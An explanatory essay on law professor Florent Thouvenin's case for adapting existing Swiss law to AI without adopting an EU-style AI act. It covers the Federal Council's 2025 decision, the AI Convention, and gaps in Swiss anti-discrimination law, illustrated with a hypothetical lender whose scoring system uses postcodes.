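# Florent Thouvenin's case for adapting existing Swiss law to AI instead of passing an AI act

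## Switzerland's choice and Thouvenin's part in it

Florent Thouvenin is professor of information and communications law at the University of Zurich. Since 2021 he has argued in a series of publications about how Swiss law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Switzerland has no general AI law like the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties for AI systems by level of risk. Thouvenin thinks Switzerland should not copy the act. He wants courts and authorities to apply existing laws, and parliament to amend those laws where they leave people unprotected. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, chose an approach close to his, and its departments are now drafting the amendments.

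Thouvenin works mainly on copyright and data protection and chairs the steering committee of the University of Zurich's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL), according to his university profile page, *Florent Thouvenin*. This background shows in his proposals, which often add new rules to the Federal Act on Data Protection (the Data Protection Act), even a ban on discrimination, which few readers would look for there.

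Thouvenin did not oppose regulation at first. His *Publikationsliste* (2026) lists a January 2021 newspaper article, written with fellow jurists Nadja Braun Binder and Melinda Lohmann, whose title translates as "Switzerland needs rules for the use of artificial intelligence". That June, the three wrote about the need for action in Swiss law in the online law journal *Jusletter*, with Thomas Burri, Monika Simmler and Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger. A position paper of the university's Digital Society Initiative followed in November, with fifteen co-authors. In June 2024, Thouvenin and Stephanie Volz, the ITSL's managing director, published four white papers, on transparency, discrimination, manipulation and data protection. A fifth, on copyright, followed a year later.

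Thouvenin makes the argument most fully in three works. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz* ("A legal framework for the use of AI in Switzerland"), Thouvenin and Volz (2024) make the general case and work through discrimination, data protection and transparency. A 2025 expert opinion that Thouvenin co-wrote covers only algorithmic discrimination. In the most recent work, an article of 30 March 2026 titled *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) asks what Switzerland must change in its transparency and data protection rules for private parties in order to implement an international AI treaty it signed in 2025.

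### The harm and not the technology

Thouvenin and Volz argue in their 2024 article that the law should address the harm and not the technology. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of where the applicant comes from. On their view, the wrong lies in refusing someone on that ground, and the applicant should have the same protection whether the refusal came from a clerk, an old-fashioned scoring formula or a neural network. They therefore call for a technology-neutral rule against discrimination, which would apply in the same way whether or not anyone uses a technology, and whichever technology it is. The rule would cover decisions by people, by AI systems and by technologies that do not exist yet.

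They name five areas in which AI can do harm or put people at a legal disadvantage: discrimination, manipulation, data protection, transparency and liability. None of these is new to the law, and a good deal of Swiss law already applies. They expect much of the work to be interpretation, with courts and authorities deciding what an existing provision means when an AI system is involved. But some of these problems take new forms with AI, and for those they want parliament to make specific additions to the law.

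Thouvenin's proposal is less modest than the phrase "existing law" suggests. The most far-reaching remedy he and his colleagues consider for discrimination is a new general equal treatment act, which would change Swiss private law more than many rules that mention AI by name. Thouvenin differs from supporters of an AI act over what the rules should regulate, and one can share his view while wanting quite a lot of new law.

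### Two meanings of "horizontal"

Much of the Swiss debate uses the terms "horizontal" and "vertical", which easily mislead. Lawyers call a rule horizontal if it applies across all sectors, and vertical, or sector-specific, if it covers one field or product, such as medical devices or automated vehicles. A horizontal rule may be about AI or about conduct in general. The AI Act is a horizontal law about AI, and it places the same requirements on exam grading and credit scoring because both use AI. The Data Protection Act is a horizontal law about conduct in general, and it applies to hospitals, banks and dating sites whether or not they use AI.

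Thouvenin and Volz use the word in both senses within a few pages. When they criticise the AI Act, they object that its horizontal requirements come on top of the existing product safety rules for each sector. When they set out their own proposal, they rest it on provisions that they also describe as horizontal:

- the personality right in Article 28 of the Civil Code, which protects a person's integrity, privacy and honour against others;
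- the general clause of the Unfair Competition Act;
- the general law of damages in the Code of Obligations;
- the Data Protection Act.

The legislature should also check sector-specific rules, such as those on medical devices or automated vehicles, and adapt them if they are inadequate for AI.

"Sector-specific", the usual label for the Swiss approach, therefore describes only part of what Thouvenin proposes. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), uses the label in this way. Braun Binder and Thouvenin (2024) spoke more exactly of a combination of generally applicable and sector-specific rules in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, slides for a talk that October. Someone who took the label literally would deal with a discriminatory credit algorithm in banking law, whereas Thouvenin would use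 a provision in a general law that would also bind landlords and insurers.

Thouvenin accepts some mention of AI in general law. The 2024 article recommends a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and suggests putting it in the Data Protection Act. This duty applies only where AI is used, so it is not technology-neutral by the article's own definition. The exception is small, but it shows that he strongly prefers neutral rules without treating neutrality as a strict principle.

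### The AI Act and the AI Convention

Two international texts frame the Swiss choice. The AI Act is the more detailed one, and Thouvenin and Volz read it as product safety law whose rules become stricter as the risk rises. It prohibits some practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools and, in principle, real-time remote biometric identification of people in public spaces. It mainly regulates high-risk systems, such as those that assess pupils, filter job applications or check creditworthiness. Their makers must manage risks, ensure data quality, log what the system does, document how it works, enable human oversight and assess whether the system meets these requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the Act requires only transparency. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content must carry a label.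 Further provisions cover general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. Fines go up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, and up to 35 million euros or 7% for prohibited practices. The higher of the two amounts is the limit, except for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, for which it is the lower.

The AI Convention is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024, and Switzerland took a leading part in drafting it. The treaty binds states, but Thouvenin explains that its provisions are not directly applicable, so each state has to turn them into domestic law. States have wide discretion in how they do this because the text sets goals without prescribing measures. The discretion is widest for the private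 sector. States must apply the Convention to the use of AI by public authorities, but for companies and other private actors they need only address the risks and effects that arise. Only two provisions are fairly concrete for the private sector, one on identifying AI-generated content and one on telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Thouvenin reads the remaining obligations narrowly and sees little that Switzerland must change for private parties.

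### From the 2019 report to the decision of 2025

In 2018, the Federal Council set up a working group of federal departments on AI, which reported in December 2019. According to Thouvenin and Volz, the group essentially concluded that there was no immediate need to act. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) adds that the group thought the general legal framework sufficient in principle but found a considerable need for clarification and action in certain areas of application. The Federal Council responded in 2020 with guidelines for the federal administration. In the following years, members of parliament submitted numerous motions and questions calling for rules on AI.

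On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked the department responsible for communications and the foreign ministry to prepare, by the end of 2024, an overview of possible approaches to regulating AI. The options had to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with both the AI Act and the AI Convention. Officials compared 20 countries and found no approach that clearly prevailed. They also consulted business, academia and civil society. The Federal Office of Communications then assessed the options against three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and strengthening public trust in AI.

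The overview describes three approaches, each of which goes further than the one before:

1. Switzerland carries on as before and adapts its law topic by topic and sector by sector, with no coordinated federal approach to problems that cut across sectors.
2. It ratifies the AI Convention. In a minimal version the state takes on more extensive duties than private actors; in a fuller version the duties of both are similar.
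3. It ratifies the Convention and implements it in line with the AI Act. This could ease access to the EU market for Swiss products with AI components, at the price of a high level of regulation.

In 2024, Thouvenin and Volz had instead seen two main options. Switzerland could choose "autonomous adoption" of the AI Act, copying EU law without being obliged to, or it could apply existing Swiss law and revise it selectively. Their first objection to adopting the Act was that it focuses on a technology that is still changing fast. Their second option resembles the government's first in method, but the government's option has no coordinated answer to cross-sector problems, which would fit badly with a proposal that relies so heavily on general law.

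On 12 February 2025, the date of the overview, the Federal Council decided to ratify the Convention and make the required changes to Swiss law. It plans to make these changes as specific to sectors and topics as possible, and to confine general rules across sectors to central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. In effect, the government chose the second approach but kept the working method of the first. Albert Rösti, the Federal Council member in charge of communications, signed the Convention on 27 March 2025.

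A year after the Federal Council rejected the option of regulating AI as a technology, Thouvenin wrote that it had done so "zu Recht" (rightly). He cites the same view in his own earlier work, a white paper by the consultancy PwC and an article in a lawyers' journal. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision on the day it was made. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* ("Good news from the Federal Council") quotes the government's overview, which uses the same vocabulary as Thouvenin in calling Switzerland's technology-neutral rules a stable foundation in principle.

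Thouvenin is better described as an early and detailed advocate of the approach than as its author. His advocacy is not evidence that he brought about the decision, since the idea had several supporters, the 2019 report had already leaned towards existing law, and officials heard many outside experts. Thouvenin himself traces the decision to the overview and to the federal administration's analyses on which it rests.

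The government also differs from Thouvenin in starting from what the Convention requires, while he starts from the harm AI can cause. Its four priorities are transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. They do not include liability and manipulation, two of the five areas in the 2024 article. In the 2026 article, Thouvenin urges the legislature to go beyond the Convention where that would improve Swiss law, for example on automated decisions and the use of personal data to train AI models.

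### The timetable

Under the 2025 decision, the justice department had until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation, in which the government publishes a bill for comment before sending it to parliament. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report on the work. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that the consultation is now set for spring 2027 and that the Federal Office of Justice is responsible for the binding measures. Until then there is no official bill to compare with Thouvenin's proposals, and parliament will still have to debate the bill after the consultation.

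The government released two documents in October. One gives an overview of current and planned measures across sectors, based on a survey of all federal bodies. The other is a guide to drawing up an AI code, which Swiss IT Magazine describes as a toolbox for associations and companies that want to adopt voluntary measures. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that both belong to a two-level plan, with binding law on one level and guidelines and voluntary commitments on the other. The core of Thouvenin's proposal concerns enforceable law and has no real counterpart to the second level, though he accepts self-regulation where he thinks it works, as with the Swiss Press Council's guidance on AI in journalism.

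The government is cautious about international rules too. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Rösti called international AI governance a good thing provided it was "minimal". Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that in November the Federal Council opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the motion's underlying concern. Parliamentarians proposed the motion in anticipation of an AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027, shortly after the consultation is due to open.

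## Why he would not copy the EU's AI Act

In their 2024 article, Thouvenin and Volz consider whether Switzerland should copy the AI Act before presenting their own proposal. They find one argument for doing so, easier access to the EU market, and several against. The strongest objection, in their view, is that the act regulates a technology.

### A law about one technology

EU lawmakers call the AI Act technology-neutral because it does not distinguish between kinds of AI. Thouvenin and Volz answer that the act is not technology-neutral in the usual legal sense, because it applies only to AI. The act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

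They are right about the word, and the boundary can look arbitrary. The act treats a bank's system for checking loan applicants as high-risk if it is a neural network that learned its rules from old loan files. It does not cover a points table that the bank's staff wrote by hand, though a refusal harms the applicant just as much.

A supporter of the act could point to two problems that Thouvenin and Volz describe in systems that learn their own rules. A faulty system repeats its mistake across a great many people, and it is often hard to find out which feature tipped the decision. Only the second problem is peculiar to AI, since a points table repeats its mistakes just as widely. That problem is a fair reason to require logs and documentation of what an AI system does, but a poor reason to make a person's protection against discrimination depend on whether AI was involved.

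Thouvenin and Volz also worry that lawmakers who regulate a young technology may miss the problems that matter, hold back its development or cause unintended effects. They give ChatGPT as an example. The European Commission presented its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and it sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose. The draft was already well advanced when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its categories did not fit a system that could do almost any task with text. Lawmakers had to revise and extend the draft heavily, and they rewrote the definition of an AI system several times.

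So a carefully prepared draft became outdated within nineteen months. It is harder to say whether a neutral law would have worked better. A general clause doesn't need rewriting when a new product appears, but the courts may take years to work out what it means for that product. Thouvenin and Volz are aware of this, and several times they recommend writing into a statute what they believe already follows from existing law, so that people can be sure of it.

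### Costs, fines and the delay of 2026

Complying with the act takes a lot of work and money. Thouvenin and Volz expect this to favour large providers, which can afford to comply, fight penalties in court or pay fines as a cost of doing business.

The part about fines is the weaker half of the argument, because the caps themselves do not favour the largest companies. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the act caps fines at 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for small firms and whichever is higher for others. A small firm with a turnover of 10 million euros therefore risks at most 300,000 euros, the same 3% as a company with a turnover of 10 billion, which risks up to 300 million. The cap is proportionally highest for mid-sized firms that do not count as small. At a turnover of 200 million euros, the fixed cap of 15 million comes to 7.5%. Thouvenin and Volz mention the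 lower cap and still think the fines frightening enough to keep small providers out of the EU. They may be right, since a young firm often has no reserves.

A better argument is that the act's fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A provider has to set up risk management, write the documentation and assess its system whether it has ten customers or ten million, and a large firm can spread the expense over more customers. The act reduces this disadvantage a little by letting small firms simplify their technical documentation. Thouvenin and Volz do not estimate the costs, but they say the same effect has been visible for years under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

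Another of their examples is weaker evidence that the rules strengthen the position of large firms. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. If the rules keep even the largest firms away, they do not simply strengthen those firms' position. The example supports a different complaint, that Europeans lose access to services.

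Thouvenin and Volz add that some of the act's requirements are unclear and conflict with other EU digital laws. They read the GDPR as prohibiting fully automated decisions about individuals in principle, while the AI Act permits them under conditions. A company can still obey both laws by following the stricter one, but it has to pay a lawyer to work out which one that is.

In July 2026 an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. This supports the complaint that firms could not tell what the act required of them, but not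 the deeper objection, since the EU kept the duties and still regulates AI as a technology. Because of the delay, nobody has yet seen what the high-risk duties cost in practice or whether they drive small firms out, so the 2024 article's claims on both points remain forecasts.

Business groups find the cost argument persuasive. The business federation economiesuisse wants lasting, principle-based rules, and its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) presents AI as a matter of Swiss competitiveness. Because the federation's members would bear much of the cost of an AI act, its support is good evidence that companies expect the Swiss approach to be cheaper for them, but it does little to show that the approach protects borrowers or job applicants.

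### Medical devices and driverless cars

Thouvenin and Volz fear that the AI Act will duplicate or contradict safety rules that already apply to many products. For example, software that checks X-ray images for broken bones must already meet safety requirements as a medical device, and because it uses AI, it must also meet the act's high-risk requirements. As passed in 2024, the act reduces the overlap by letting the manufacturer combine the paperwork and go through a single assessment. But the manufacturer must still follow two sets of requirements, which lawmakers may change at different times.

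Thouvenin and Volz would rather revise the medical device rules wherever AI creates a new risk. Switzerland has done something like this for cars. Since March 2025, an ordinance on automated driving has let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways if they stay ready to take over. It also permits driverless vehicles on approved routes, with an operator watching from a control centre. These rules specify who must be able to intervene. That matters a great deal on the road, and a general AI law could hardly have specified it. The EU's AI Act likewise leaves most of the requirements for AI in cars to the EU's vehicle legislation.

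The Swiss ordinance is not technology-neutral, though, because it has to regulate automated driving specifically. Thouvenin and Volz do not object to rules of this kind, so their objection to naming a technology must apply mainly to general law. The sector method is also limited, because software that ranks job applicants or prospective tenants has no product safety regime that parliament could revise. The people it ranks depend on the general laws.

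### What full compliance leaves open

Thouvenin and Volz argue that a company can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still discriminate against people, manipulate them or cause them damage. The act does not forbid particular conduct towards people, apart from a list of prohibited practices, and it gives victims no claim to compensation. For example, a lender could document its system, check its data and train someone to supervise it, and the system might still reject far more applicants of one origin than of another.

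This description of the act is largely correct, although the prohibited practices do include some forms of manipulation. But the EU never meant the act to work alone, and it has separate directives on equal treatment and on liability for defective products. The act also helps prevent discrimination, since makers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The argument therefore shows that copying the act would not be enough on its own, which is also how Thouvenin and Volz state their conclusion. Switzerland could still copy the act and also close the gaps in its own law. Only their other objections apply to that option.

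### The EU's reasons and Switzerland's

Thouvenin and Volz think the EU passed an act with so many faults largely because its powers are limited. The EU based the act mainly on its power over the internal market, and one aim was to prevent diverging national AI laws. They argue that the EU has no power to regulate fields like education or law enforcement as such, but that a law on the technology lets it influence how schools and police forces use AI.

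Thouvenin and Volz also see political motives for the EU's approach. They think the most important reason for it was probably the ambition to set a global standard. In November 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the Commission, told the European Parliament that the EU should set the global framework for AI, as it had for data protection. A law about harmful effects inside the EU would not have become a global standard, whereas a law about the technology binds every company that wants to sell AI there. The Commission also wanted a result before its term ended in 2024, which in their view left no time to ask whether the approach made sense.

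Switzerland has neither motive, because its parliament can legislate on private law for the whole country and the Swiss cannot expect the rest of the world to follow their standard. But a rule that the EU adopted for its own reasons may still be useful elsewhere. The act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Thouvenin and Volz say little about this aim, which matters as much in Switzerland as in the EU.

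### Access to the EU market

The case for copying the act rests mainly on trade. Under a 1999 mutual recognition agreement, the EU accepts Swiss safety assessments for certain groups of products if it considers the Swiss requirements equivalent to its own. If Switzerland copied the AI Act and the agreement were extended to AI systems, a Swiss manufacturer could have its system assessed at home and sell it across the EU.

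In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz thought the agreement was unlikely to be extended to AI systems, because Switzerland and the EU had stopped updating parts of it for political reasons. As a result, Swiss makers of medical devices lost easy access to the EU market in 2021 and had to appoint representatives there. In December 2024 the two sides finished negotiating a package of agreements that would bring back regular updates. The package needs parliament's approval and can go to a popular vote, and the agreement would still have to be extended to cover AI systems. Market access, which Thouvenin and Volz called a vague hope, now looks somewhat more likely, and this part of their argument depends more on politics than on law.

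Thouvenin and Volz also reply that, with or without the agreement, copying the act would extend its burden to companies that serve only Swiss customers. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce results that people use there, have to comply with the act whatever Swiss law requires. Thouvenin and Volz add that Swiss rules should not contradict those of the EU or other important markets, which limits how far Swiss rules can differ.

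### Preventing harm before it happens

AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, partly agrees with Thouvenin. In *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024) ("What kind of AI do we want?"), it doubts that a single AI law is the right approach and calls for rules that focus on the effects of systems and are technology-neutral where possible. It also warns against leaving too much to technical standards bodies dominated by industry. This is a fair worry about the AI Act, since systems that follow the official standards count as compliant.

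The disagreement is about prevention. AlgorithmWatch wants:

- mandatory impact assessments, including for systems with which public authorities make decisions;
- public registers of the systems that authorities use;
- protection against discrimination by private parties, with remedies that groups can pursue together;
- bans on uses such as biometric recognition in public spaces and social scoring, which should also cover the sale and export of the technology.

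The case for acting early is strong. Someone whose rental application an algorithm has rejected usually sees only the rejection. To enforce a right afterwards, that person must suspect a problem, find evidence and pay for a lawsuit. Most of the additions that Thouvenin and Volz propose give rights to individuals, so they depend on those individuals noticing the problem.

A defender of Thouvenin can reply that neutral law can prevent harm too. The Data Protection Act already requires an impact assessment before any data processing likely to put people at high risk, with or without AI. Parliament could extend that duty without copying the AI Act. However, the 2024 article does little to develop this side of the proposal and doesn't list any uses that Switzerland should ban. *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, an article on the Swiss plans by the law firm Wenger Vieli, asks what will happen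 to uses that the EU prohibits, such as emotion recognition at work. It notes that the Swiss approach leaves room for bans, so parliament could add them.

### Severe risks from the most capable models

The five areas of harm in the 2024 article mostly concern what an AI system does to a particular person. They do not include severe risks from the most capable models, such as large-scale attacks on infrastructure or a loss of human control over AI. The AI Act partly addresses these risks by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Wenger Vieli find that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks.

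These risks became a political issue in Switzerland in 2026, as the country prepared for the AI summit in Geneva. In September, Baptiste Hurni attacked Rösti's call for "minimal" international regulation in an
*IA* piece (Hurni, 2026). Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neutral observers would report on AI development, and the body could declare a moratorium when scientific thresholds were crossed. He also wants to ban AI systems that improve themselves autonomously.

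In October, members of all parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber, demanded that the summit concentrate on global AI risks, as Schurter reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). In November, the government, the Federal Council, opposed a motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories, Inside IT reports. They wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. But the Federal Council recommends accepting another motion, supported by members of all groups, that calls for an ambitious summit and the money for it, according to Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, similar to what exists for nuclear energy and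 large banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models.

None of these politicians asks Switzerland to copy the AI Act. Thouvenin could support an international treaty without changing his domestic proposal, and a small country could do little on its own about models developed in the United States or China. The difficulty is with his principle of neutral rules, because compensation is worth little after a catastrophe and a duty to test the most capable models has to single them out. Swiss law already makes such exceptions, with separate federal acts on nuclear energy and genetic engineering. Someone who otherwise prefers neutral rules could treat the most capable AI models the same way, but Thouvenin and Volz did not consider this in 2024.

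### A framework act

Changes spread over many laws can leave gaps between them. The Data Protection Act covers only the processing of personal data, and the Unfair Competition Act covers only conduct in the market. Enforcement also differs, since the data protection commissioner can investigate a breach of data protection law, while a person who relies on the personality right has to sue. Under the AI Act, each EU member state must set up at least one market surveillance authority, and the Commission has an AI Office. Thouvenin and Volz call this apparatus impressive but do not propose a similar one.

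They offer a partial answer to the problem of scattered rules. In their conclusion, they recommend that parliament enact the changes in a framework act (*Rahmengesetz*) and integrate them into existing laws as far as possible. They do not explain what this act would contain. They may mean only a single bill that amends several laws at once, which the Swiss parliament can pass. In that case, officials would draft the amendments together, with consistent terms, and no separate AI law would remain.

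But the words "as far as possible" suggest that some provisions might not fit anywhere else. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system could go into the Data Protection Act, as Thouvenin and Volz suggest, or stay in the framework act beside a definition of AI. If it stayed there, Switzerland would have a short AI act after all, but without risk classes, conformity assessments or a dedicated authority.

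## Discrimination and damage: the gaps in Swiss law

The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination on grounds such as origin, sex, age, language and religion, but the ban binds only the state. No general rule expressly stops a bank, a landlord or an insurer from treating people worse on these grounds. Thouvenin and Volz think the ban is too narrow, because those who use AI to decide about people are often private companies. They add that most neighbouring countries have general bans for private parties.

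*Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* ("Protection against algorithmic discrimination"), by Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025), surveys the partial rules that apply to private parties. The Gender Equality Act bans sex discrimination only in working life, so it does not help a woman if a bank refuses her a loan because of her sex. The Disability Equality Act also covers companies that offer services to the public, but they breach it only if they treat disabled people markedly worse. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to refuse someone a service offered to the public because of race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and this can include a refusal by an algorithm. But the offence requires intent, which a lender that merely bought a faulty scoring system usually lacks.

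### A lender that uses postcodes

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the gap in Swiss law, a private lender uses an AI system trained on its old loan files, with postcodes among the inputs. The system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B, whose families come from another country. It has no data on anyone's origin.

If many people from group B live in the same few districts, the postcode can stand in for their origin. Lawyers call it proxy discrimination when seemingly neutral data correlate with a protected trait and put people with that trait at a disadvantage. The bias often comes from the training data. The lender's clerks may have turned down people from those districts for years, and the system learned to do the same. Or the old files may contain so few borrowers from group B that the system never learned to recognise the reliable ones. If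 the lender trains the next version on this one's decisions, the bias can persist or grow.

A biased system affects far more applicants than a prejudiced clerk, but the larger numbers also make the bias easier to detect. With groups of 1,000, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five percentage points, and here the gap is 18 points.

The figures still do not prove unlawful discrimination. Suppose the applicants' incomes looked like this:

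| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 750 | 525 | 300 | 210 |
| No steady income | 250 | 75 | 700 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 420 |

In both groups, the system approves 70% of applicants with a steady income and 30% of those without. The whole gap between the groups' overall approval rates comes from the difference in incomes, which a lender has good reason to consider. If both groups had the same incomes, the overall rates could be identical and the postcode could be to blame.

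To tell the two situations apart, someone can run pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the postcode through the system and check whether the answers change. Braun Binder and colleagues suggest such tests with synthetic job applications, and consider it an advantage of AI that people can test and correct a system this way. Thouvenin, Volz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diskriminierung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, an article for lawyers on the technical causes of bias, that only legal and technical measures together can reduce the danger of discrimination.

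### Direct or indirect discrimination

Under Swiss law, discrimination is direct if someone is disadvantaged because of a protected trait, and indirect if a neutral rule especially disadvantages a protected group without good reason. So far the Federal Supreme Court has found indirect discrimination only in cases about sex, such as low pay in jobs held mostly by women. If an applicant complains of discrimination based on her origin, her case therefore depends heavily on whether the law treats the use of her postcode as direct or indirect discrimination.

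Many lawyers abroad treat proxy discrimination as indirect. Braun Binder and colleagues treat it as direct, because the system disadvantages people based on the trait that the proxy represents. Otherwise, they argue, anyone could evade the ban by choosing a suitable proxy.

This is convincing when the proxy does little except reveal the trait. It is harder to apply to the lender, since a postcode may also reflect rents or job losses in the area, which affect whether people repay. The opinion leaves open how much proof a claimant would need. According to the opinion, courts can be expected to ask for statistics showing that the system disadvantages a relevant share of the protected group, but that comes close to how courts identify indirect discrimination. The opinion also states that the classification makes no difference because both forms are unlawful. Its analysis of private law suggests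 otherwise, since it casts doubt on whether the personality right covers indirect discrimination at all.

Intersectional discrimination, which involves a combination of protected traits, is harder still. Suppose the lender approves 300 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women in group A, but 270 of 500 men and only 150 of 500 women in group B. A court would find a gap of 12 percentage points if it looked only at sex, and 18 if it looked only at origin. But the approval rate for women in group B is 30 points lower than for men or women in group A. Swiss courts examine each trait separately, and the authors found no concrete proposal for a different approach.

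### Using the personality right

Thouvenin and his colleagues discuss three ways to close the gap for private parties. The only one that needs no new law relies on Article 28 of the Civil Code, which lets people sue anyone who unlawfully infringes their personality. Thouvenin and Volz argued in 2024 that a decision based on a trait such as origin, sex or religion can readily count as an infringement, because these traits help to define who a person is.

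An applicant from group B would have to prove that the lender treated her worse because of her origin. The lender could reply that she had consented or that an overriding private or public interest justified the decision. Courts are reluctant to accept purely commercial interests, so the lender would probably need to show that the postcode helps to predict repayment.

No authority enforces the personality right, so the applicant would have to sue. Existing law also lets an association that represents the group sue to stop the practice, remove its effects or have a court declare it unlawful, but not to claim damages.

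The Federal Supreme Court has never accepted that discrimination as such infringes the personality right. Braun Binder and colleagues find several scholars who say it does and none who expressly disagree. They see more potential in this reading than anywhere else in existing law, but think the court is unlikely to take a step that is normally up to parliament. The lender's victims would therefore be unlikely to win by relying on interpretation of existing law alone.

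### Adding a principle to the Data Protection Act

Parliament could instead add one sentence to the Data Protection Act, saying that processing someone's personal data must not lead to discrimination against them. A lender can hardly decide on a loan without processing the applicant's data, so the rule would cover a clerk working from a file as well as an AI system. Thouvenin and Volz believe that the act's principle of good faith already implies such a ban, but they would make it explicit for legal certainty.

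The applicant would have to show that the lender's use of her data led to discrimination. The lender could again plead an overriding interest, which the act already recognizes as possible for credit checks under certain conditions. The applicant could still sue, because a breach of the act's principles is by statute an infringement of personality. Parliament would thus settle, for discrimination through data, the question that the Federal Supreme Court has left open.

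The data protection commissioner could also help her. He can investigate on his own initiative or after a complaint, and order the lender to change or stop the processing. For someone who cannot afford a lawsuit, this may help more than a stronger legal claim.

In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz mentioned only advantages of this solution. A year later, Braun Binder and colleagues called it alien to data protection law, whose purpose is to protect privacy and give people some control over their data. They also warned that the commissioner is already very busy and has no special expertise in discrimination. More staff could solve the problem of workload and expertise. The objection about data protection law is mainly about keeping the statutes tidy, which matters less to rejected applicants than to legal scholars.

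### A general equal-treatment act

The most far-reaching solution is a general act that bans direct and indirect discrimination by the state and by private parties. Its rules of proof would change the lender's case most. The applicant would only have to make discrimination credible, and the lender would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. The Gender Equality Act already applies this rule to most workplace disputes, and Braun Binder and colleagues think that systematic differences in results can be enough to require an explanation from the employer.

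By the same logic, the lender could have to explain the gap between 600 and 420 approvals. It might then produce the income figures from the table. The applicant could reply that the income criterion disadvantages group B more, but the lender should be able to justify that criterion easily. If the lender could show no difference in income or other risk factors, it would probably lose.

Proceedings would be free except for abusive claims, and specialised organisations could sue. Their right to do so might be modelled on the Disability Equality Act, which lets national organisations that have existed for at least ten years take action when a disadvantage affects many people. Parliament could list typical justifications and, as Thouvenin and Volz suggested in 2024, set a threshold so that trivial differences do not count. It could also confine the act to fields such as work, education and consumption,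 or start with a law against racial discrimination.

Such an act would restrict freedom of contract, since the lender could no longer choose its customers freely. The authors think the problem is serious enough to justify this. To limit the burden, they suggest that the act could require negligence for orders to stop and intent for compensation.

That suggestion would weaken the act just where AI is involved. A lender that doesn't know what its system has learned rarely discriminates on purpose, so most of the system's victims would get no compensation. The suggestion is also stricter on victims than the ordinary rules, under which someone who invokes the personality right can obtain an order to stop without showing fault, and negligence is enough for damages.

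Even the lighter burden of proof helps only people who have some evidence. The applicant can ask for her own data but not for other people's, so she cannot work out approval rates by origin. The lender may not know them either if it doesn't record origin. In the EU, some developers stopped processing sensitive data to avoid discrimination and then found that they could no longer check for it. The AI Act now allows such checks under strict conditions. Braun Binder and colleagues think private companies in Switzerland need no special permission, because the Data Protection Act does not prohibit processing sensitive data and looking for discrimination will usually justify it. An organisation with the right to sue could ask the court to appoint an expert to test the system with synthetic applications, but someone would first have to suspect the lender of discriminating.

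### What changed in 2025

The Federal Commission for Women's Issues (EKF) and the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR) commissioned the 2025 opinion, which Nadja Braun Binder, Thouvenin, Volz and Liliane Obrecht wrote. The four conclude that Swiss law protects people inadequately against discrimination by both humans and algorithms, and they recommend technology-neutral rules, ideally in a general equal-treatment act.

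This keeps the principle of 2024 but changes the order of preference. In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz called the general act the most comprehensive solution without choosing it. That October, Braun Binder and Thouvenin presented slides in which they only sorted the options into a new law, an amendment and the application of existing law. By 2025 the new law was the clear favourite. Four people wrote the opinion, so the change may not reflect Thouvenin's view alone, but he put his name to it.

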